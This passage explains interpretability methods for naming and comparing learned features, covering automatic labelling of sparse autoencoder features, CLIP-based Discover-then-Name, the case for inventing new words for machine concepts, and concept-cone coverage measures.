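People usually need to describe a learned feature in words before they can use it, and this step can bring human concepts back into the analysis. The usual method is to show a language model some texts on which the feature is strong and others on which it is weak, and ask it what the first group has in common. To score the resulting label, researchers have a language model mark which texts in a further set contain the concept, then measure how well these marks agree with the feature's strength on each text.

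A good score does not show that the network uses the feature. Rocchi and colleagues cite evidence that even SAEs with random weights can get high scores. Labels can also mislead a comparison. Suppose networks A and B each have two activations and a feature whose strength is the sum of those activations, or zero if the sum is negative.

| Input | Feature in A | Feature in B |
|---|---|---|
| Red animal | 3 | 3 |
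| Blue animal | 1 | 0 |
| Red vehicle | 0 | 1 |
| Blue vehicle | 0 | 0 |

We can score a label by correlating the feature's activations with a list that has 1 for inputs the label fits and 0 for the rest. "Red animal" is the best label for both features, with a score of 0.94, so they get the same name, which hides the difference in their weaker activations. If we allow only the single words "animal", "vehicle", "red" and "blue", the best label is "animal" for A's feature and "red" for B's, each with a score of 0.82, and the features look unrelated. Their correlation with each other is 0.83 whichever labels we use, so researchers should match features by their activations and use the names only to describe them.

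Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, name features without a language model. They trained an SAE on the image activations of CLIP, which places pictures and text in the same space. They then compared each feature's direction, d, with CLIP's text vector T(v) for each of the 20,000 most common English words:

name = the word v with the highest cos(d, T(v)).

In a user study, people found that the pictures that most activated an SAE feature had more in common than those that most activated an individual CLIP neuron. The SAE features' names were also generally more accurate. Features whose directions were far from any word had pictures with less in common, and some features with consistent pictures had inaccurate names.

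The names depended on the word list. Two features were both named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those phrases to the list gave each feature a more precise name. Removing "bridge" from the list changed the names to "Prague", a city with a well-known arch bridge, and "Lisbon", a city with a well-known suspension bridge. The features had not changed, but without the right word in the list, they looked like features for places.

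Rao and colleagues also tested whether the names were useful. They trained a classifier on pictures in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, then tested it on pictures that mixed the two. When they kept only the features whose names related to birds, accuracy on land birds over water rose from 71 to 87 per cent, so the names were accurate enough to separate birds from backgrounds. But on a fixed list of labelled attributes, the SAE matched the human labels less well than a direct search with CLIP (18.3 against 22.0). This again suggests that SAEs are not the best tool for known concepts.

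### Whether existing words are enough

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that no list of existing words will be enough to understand AI, because humans and machines divide up the world differently. Calling a neuron a "sentiment neuron", for example, encourages people to assume that it represents what they mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues recommend inventing new words, or neologisms, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. A good neologism would be specific enough to be informative but general enough to be useful in many contexts.

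The method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector that represents it. The training data consist of prompts containing the word, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. The rest of the model stays fixed, so the model behaves as before when a prompt does not contain the new word.

They demonstrated this with two human concepts in a Gemma model. The first new word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. On the test prompts, the model produced responses of the right length much more often with the new word than with "ensure", which never succeeded.

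The second new word was a request for variety. In the test, the model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Guessing at random would find the right number within ten attempts 69 per cent of the time. The original model nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the number even within 100 attempts. The new word made the model's guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

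These experiments show that a new word can control a model more precisely than an existing one, but not that the model has concepts people lack, because people defined both length and variety. A third experiment came closer to showing this. The researchers trained a new word on responses that the model had rated highly or poorly. When they asked for "extremely good" responses, with the new word in place of "good", the model rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. The word captured some of the model's preferences, but the effect was modest.

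Hewitt and colleagues' best evidence that humans and machines have different concepts is a study of AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Earlier researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from it and taught them to four leading grandmasters. Other evidence suggests a smaller difference. Image networks came much closer to human odd-one-out choices after a linear transformation of their representations, so much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each feature. English also already has a word, "pool", for the learned group of swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, though the group may look odd in a taxonomy.

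The premise is therefore plausible for some concepts, but its strongest version is hard to test. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts people and machines seem to share will differ on close inspection, but the same is probably true of concepts any two people seem to share. A more useful question is whether a machine's version of a concept predicts the machine's behaviour better than the human version does.

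One objection to inventing words is that people can already describe any concept with a longer phrase. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. This is a good reason to invent words, but it does not establish the stronger claim that we cannot understand AI without them.

A more serious objection is that a new word does not explain the concept it refers to. To find out what the model's version of "good" meant, the researchers had to read its responses and describe them in ordinary English as effusive and rich in language. If that description is accurate, existing words were enough, and if no description is possible, people can use the new word without knowing what it means. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. The chess example suggests that people can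 sometimes be taught the concept, but that requires more than a name.

The proposal's caution about naming features may be its most useful part for comparing networks. If two models each have a feature related to sentiment, researchers could call the features "sentiment-A" and "sentiment-B" until they have checked that both respond to the same inputs.

### Concept cones

Rocchi and colleagues combine named and learned concepts by treating both as directions in the same activation space. The named directions come from a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that scores a list of labelled concepts and then predicts the class from those scores. The learned directions come from an SAE.

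If the directions are the rows of D, their concept cone is the set of all points αD that we can reach with non-negative weights α. To test whether the SAE's cone contains a named direction vᵢ, the researchers find the weights αᵢ that minimise

‖vᵢ − αD‖² + λ‖α‖₁,

where the second term favours small weights and combinations of few features. They summarise the result as

coverage = Σ‖αᵢD‖² / Σ‖vᵢ‖².

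Suppose the vocabulary for network A contains "animal", with direction (2, 0), and "red", with direction (0, 1). The dictionary has learned "red animal", (2, 1), and "blue animal", (2, −1). If λ is zero, averaging the two learned directions gives "animal" exactly. The closest they can get to "red" is (0.4, 0.2), whose squared length is 20 per cent of that of "red". The coverage is (4 + 0.2) / (4 + 1) = 0.84.

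Rocchi and colleagues used two other measures. R² measures how well a linear model predicts the named concepts' activations from the SAE's features. Alignment averages how closely each learned feature correlates with its nearest named concept, in both direction and activation. They compared trained TopK SAEs with untrained ones on ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs. The table gives the results for trained SAEs, with results for untrained SAEs in brackets.

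| Network and pictures | Coverage | R² | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 (0.65) | 0.96 (0.85) | 0.08 (0.06) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 (0.87) | 0.71 (0.32) | 0.21 (0.10) |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.01 (0.91) | 0.76 (0.20) | 0.34 (0.13) |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 (0.87) | 0.77 (0.27) | 0.35 (0.16) |

The untrained SAEs had much higher coverage because directions scattered at random form a very wide cone. The SAEs had twice as many features as the layer had dimensions, and with that many random directions, the cone has an even chance of filling the whole space. High coverage alone is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has learned meaningful concepts. R² also needs a baseline, since the untrained SAE reached 0.85 on the bird photographs.

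The trained SAEs did better on the other two measures, so their features are more closely related to the named concepts than random ones are. But at least for TopK, the low coverage on ImageNet counts against the hypothesis that a good SAE's cone should contain the named concepts. On the bird photographs, standard and JumpReLU SAEs had coverage of 0.58 to 0.75, compared with 0.14 to 0.25 for TopK. Allowing more features to be active raised coverage and R² but reduced the alignment of directions.

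These measures assess how well an SAE recovers a human vocabulary, which Rocchi and colleagues treat as only a partial reference. Swapping the two sets of directions would identify concepts the vocabulary misses, without requiring words for them. In the example, the vocabulary's cone contains "red animal" but not "blue animal", (2, −1). The closest point in the cone is (2, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, −1), the direction for blue.

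Researchers could do this for two networks to check whether the same vocabulary covers both equally well. They would need to compare the results with those for random directions, since a large vocabulary could cover features by chance. They would also need to leave out features that do not recur when they retrain the SAE.
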